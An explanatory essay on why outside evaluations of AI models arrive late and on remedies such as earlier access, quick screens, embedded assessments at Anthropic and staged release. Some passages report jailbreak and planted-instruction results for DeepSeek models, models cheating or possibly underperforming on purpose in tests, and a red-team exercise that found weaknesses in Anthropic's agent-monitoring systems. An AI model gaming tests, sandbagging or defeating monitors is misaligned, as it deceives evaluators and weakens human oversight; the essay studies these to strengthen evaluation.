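CAISI published its evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, 253 days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, 125 days after an updated version of R1, and 40 days after DeepSeek-V3.1. METR had published a result for R1 45 days after its release, although CAISI's evaluation covered a wider range of questions.

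CAISI found that the DeepSeek models trailed the best American ones. The best American model it tested solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker. With a common jailbreaking method, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents based on it were also far more likely to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

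The capability finding was mildly reassuring because it suggested that DeepSeek had not given attackers abilities beyond those of the leading American models. The safeguards finding came too late for many users. CAISI noted that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The US government also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it wants other countries to adopt American AI.

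A late evaluation result for an open-weight model can still help a government warn companies that build products on the model, or decide whether to allow it on official computers. If the model is good at finding software flaws, agencies can help hospitals and utilities fix theirs before more attackers learn to use the model. These measures protect potential victims without the developer's help, but each week of delay gives attackers more time with the model before the defences are ready.

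## What would shorten the delay or make it matter less?

Third-party results come late because evaluators get models late, have too few people for the number of releases, and start most tests only when a launch is near. Earlier access, faster testing, and testing during development address these causes. Developers can also limit the harm done by late results.

### Earlier access

If an evaluation takes two weeks, an evaluator who gets a near-final checkpoint three weeks before release can finish by release day. Earlier access also shortens the delay when several models are released close together. If four models come out on the same day and one team needs two weeks for each, the average lag is five weeks. With access four weeks before release, the team finishes two evaluations by release day and the others two and four weeks later, so the average lag falls to a week and a half.

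With earlier access, an evaluation team can deliver each result sooner, but its backlog will keep growing if it permanently lacks the staff to test models as fast as developers release them.

Developers can shorten a promised testing window when they move a launch date earlier, so some proposals set a minimum, usually 20 business days. Requiring that long for every small update would be excessive. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and low-risk models, fuller access for significant jumps in capability, and the most extensive access for step changes or when the release decision depends on the result. Minimum windows could follow the same scale. Evaluators would then need to see the developer's internal scores early, because otherwise the developer alone would decide how big the jump was.

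A minimum window guarantees evaluators time to test, but not that they will produce a result. To guarantee a result, a developer has to wait for it before release, as OpenAI roughly did when it held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 until the US government had tested the model. The main objections are that customers would wait longer for a useful product, a competitor might launch first, and an overloaded evaluator could block a release by falling behind. To limit the delay, the developer could wait for the result or for a fixed number of weeks, whichever came first.

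Competitive pressure would remain unless the main developers accepted the same rule. They have at least shown interest in slowing down together. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. A common minimum window would require much less than a slowdown, but developers who stayed out could still launch first.

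### Testing more models with the same staff

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, a large sum for an organisation of about 30 people. It plans to use the money to study autonomous capabilities, track self-improving AI, test monitoring systems, assess risks and investigate incidents. It will therefore have to divide its staff between measuring new models' time horizons and several other projects.

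METR already runs its tests automatically, so automation can save the most time in the review that follows. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had AI read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. METR expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

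AI reviewers also make mistakes, and METR and Redwood Research often found them unreliable when investigating the Hugging Face attack. People can check a random sample of the runs that the AI reviewer passed, but a small sample gives little assurance. If 2% of those runs involved cheating, a sample of 50 would contain none of them 36% of the time. A sample of 150 would reduce that to 5%.

Reviewers can save more time by concentrating on the runs that most affect the result. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, or 186 runs at six per task. For a strong model, reviewers could read all 186 and leave most runs of the shorter tasks to software.

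Shared tools such as AISI's Inspect save evaluators from each building and repairing the same software, and make it easier for one evaluator to run another's tasks. But an error in shared software can affect everyone's results at once. METR noticed differences between Inspect and its own software because it ran five models in both, and occasional comparisons like this would help catch such errors.

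Evaluators can also divide the work. METR specialises in long autonomous tasks and SecureBio in biology. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This avoids duplication, but if the only evaluator for a risk skips a model, nobody tests that model for that risk. A public list of which evaluator is testing which released model would reveal such gaps with little effort. Outsiders could also use it to check whether a missing result is still to come.

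Developers have the staff and computing power to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to do this, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Such testing could add capacity quickly, but each company would benefit from finding faults in its rival's product and from being lenient about risks they share.

Giving more organisations access to unreleased models also creates more targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

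### What a quick screen can miss

An evaluator can also give every model a short automated test and reserve the full evaluation for models that the test flags. AISI planned its tiers of testing this way.

Suppose one team faces 18 releases in 24 weeks. Fully evaluating every model, at two weeks each, would take 36 weeks. Screening each model for two days would take 7.2 weeks in total, and if six models were flagged, fully evaluating those would take another 12. The combined 19.2 weeks would leave the team 4.8 weeks to catch up when releases bunch together.

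The screen will miss some models that need a full evaluation. If three of the 18 have a dangerous new capability and the screen has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, there is a 49% chance that it misses at least one. A screen with no biology tasks could miss all three if their dangerous capabilities were biological. The screen could also miss abilities that appear only after days of elicitation, or a model that fails on purpose.

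Small improvements can add up without triggering a full evaluation. Suppose the screen flags a model only if its time horizon is at least 50% longer than its predecessor's. Four successive increases of 20% would double the horizon, and the screen would flag none of them. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one they fully evaluated.

Evaluators can estimate how much a screen misses by fully testing a few randomly chosen models that it didn't flag. In the example, two of these tests would take four more weeks and leave the team less than a week to spare, while one test would leave almost three weeks. Even if the screen misses some things, screening every model is better than skipping a third of them, as long as nobody presents a passed screen as a full evaluation.

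### Testing before a launch is near

Evaluators could also test checkpoints at intervals during training. By release day they would have a recent result for a similar model, and would only need to check what had changed. In November 2025, METR planned broader, periodic assessments of each company, using capability tests, extrapolation, real-world evidence and information from the company. It wanted to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

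Regular assessments can still be slow. METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 came out on 19 May, 49 days after the period ended. But a developer that released a model in April would already have had an outside team familiar with its recent systems.

Evaluators need more access for this than developers usually give outsiders, which is one reason for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues argue that working inside the company lets evaluators follow up unexpected findings and see how staff use a model. Working on-site can also be more secure, because the developer can keep sensitive material on its premises. Nuclear power, banking and food production already have on-site inspections.

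METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

The second was METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation's limits show the value of arranging access in advance. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also mentions a three-week exercise in which the same two organisations tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

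In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. CNA reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

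Six people are about a fifth of METR's staff, so sending six to each of five developers would leave almost nobody for its other work. Embedded assessments could therefore lengthen the delay for time-horizon estimates unless METR grows or other evaluators share the work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had started a separate study at Anthropic before these commitments. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything would soon limit it.

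The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, according to METR's account as quoted by thezvi.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's scores instead of testing the models itself, and could not measure their time horizons.

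Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, the models' scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic would have gained about five extra weeks of progress in a year at the low end of that range, and almost two extra years at the high end.

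The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations are that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. One said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas.

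METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### What METR learned from its access

METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level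 of acceleration".

METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which outsiders usually don't know. The data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the access seems to have changed their minds.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR could identify the weak evidence then, but by November it also had internal data to make its own estimate.

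The public still waited 113 days after 15 July for METR's judgement of the models Anthropic had on that date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from these models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What readers could not check

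METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see what kinds of evidence METR used, but for much of it they can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods from the public, but not for preventing a second evaluator from checking the full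 report under the same confidentiality terms.

Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this and a possible conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

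The new embedded assessments have better publication terms. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what was withheld. Less established evaluators get weaker rights. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, currently including SecureBio, need approval to publish.

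These terms took negotiation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies disputed parts of this account. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* writes that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report and removed non-public information, though the researchers maintained that its main conclusions stayed the same.

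Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would give evaluators the final say over the text and let developers redact only sensitive information. Quarterly reports would be much more useful than a single study. But findings could still be up to three months old when published, so evaluators would need a faster way to report an urgent danger.

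In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, objects to the current enthusiasm for outside verification. She argues that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If she is right, researchers need open evidence to develop standards, and confidential access can't replace it. Embedded evaluators can still help by finding out what evidence exists and pressing developers to release more of it.

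### Limiting the harm from a late result

In a staged release, fewer people use a model while outsiders are still testing it. If a result takes five weeks and only 1% of the eventual users have access for the first three, total use before the result arrives is 59% lower than with a full launch on the first day. The risk falls by less if the early users are the most capable of causing harm, so the developer has to choose them carefully.

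OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 showed that a major developer can manage a staged release, but other customers had to wait while the government influenced who got the model first. The developer of an open-weight model could initially offer access only on its own servers and publish the weights after the outside tests. For those few weeks, it could still withdraw the model. Staged release does not address dangers inside the company.

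Monitoring after release can reveal misuse that no test predicted, and can help a developer respond quickly to a late evaluation result. But it depends on the developer to notice problems and act on them. METR found previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic, which is a reason for outsiders to check monitoring as well as models. Evaluators also need lasting access to older versions, or they can't repeat a test after the developer has replaced the model.

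Developers can also decide in advance how they will respond to a bad result. A useful commitment specifies which findings count, what the developer will do, who decides and how quickly. It also needs a rule for what happens if no result arrives. For example, a developer could promise to apply the safeguards for the next capability threshold if it has no outside result within 30 days of release, and to keep them in place until it gets one. The developer would then have a reason to share the model early. The rule could accept a result from any qualified evaluator, so that a company isn't punished because evaluators are busy.

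Anthropic's early warning threshold shows how hard it is to write such a rule. Suppose a policy required stronger protections once progress was twice as fast as before. METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 would not trigger them, but the 2.8 at the upper end of its confidence interval would. If the policy doesn't specify which figure counts, the company can choose after seeing the result. Using the upper end is safer but causes more false alarms, so it suits measures that are easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring.

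A developer can also rewrite its own policy. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest making a senior employee formally responsible for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. Over time, the most serious concerns would also go to a government body if the company failed to deal with them. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, but the promise came almost four months after the date when METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed.

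### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on speed | Independence | Cause left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier access with a minimum window | Staff support and possible launch delays | Brings each result forward | Better if developers can't shorten the window | Shortage of evaluators |
| Release tied to a result | Lost sales and competitive position | Removes the lag by delaying the launch | Strong if the developer can't override the rule | Risks from internal use |
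| Automation and shared tools | Software development and human checks | Shortens each evaluation | Little change | Late access |
| Quick screens | Some missed dangers | Gives every model a prompt basic result | Good if evaluators design and run them | Weak elicitation and missing types of test |
| Embedded assessments | Many skilled evaluators and security measures | Can start before release, but reports may be slow | Depends on publication rights and who chooses the evaluator | Shortage of evaluators |
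| Staged release | Delayed access for most customers | None | The developer usually controls it | Late results and internal risks |
| Advance commitments | Safeguards that may prove unnecessary | Speeds up the response, not the test | Weak if the developer interprets its own rule | Late results |

A default rule for missing results is probably the easiest first step. If suitable safeguards already exist, a developer can adopt one without hiring anyone or waiting for competitors. Earlier access and quick screens would then reduce how often the rule applied. Embedded assessments are better suited to risks that begin before release, but they draw on the same small group of experts as other evaluations.

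None of these measures lets METR estimate a time horizon beyond the longest tasks in its suite. But METR can build longer tasks before a model arrives, without waiting for early access.
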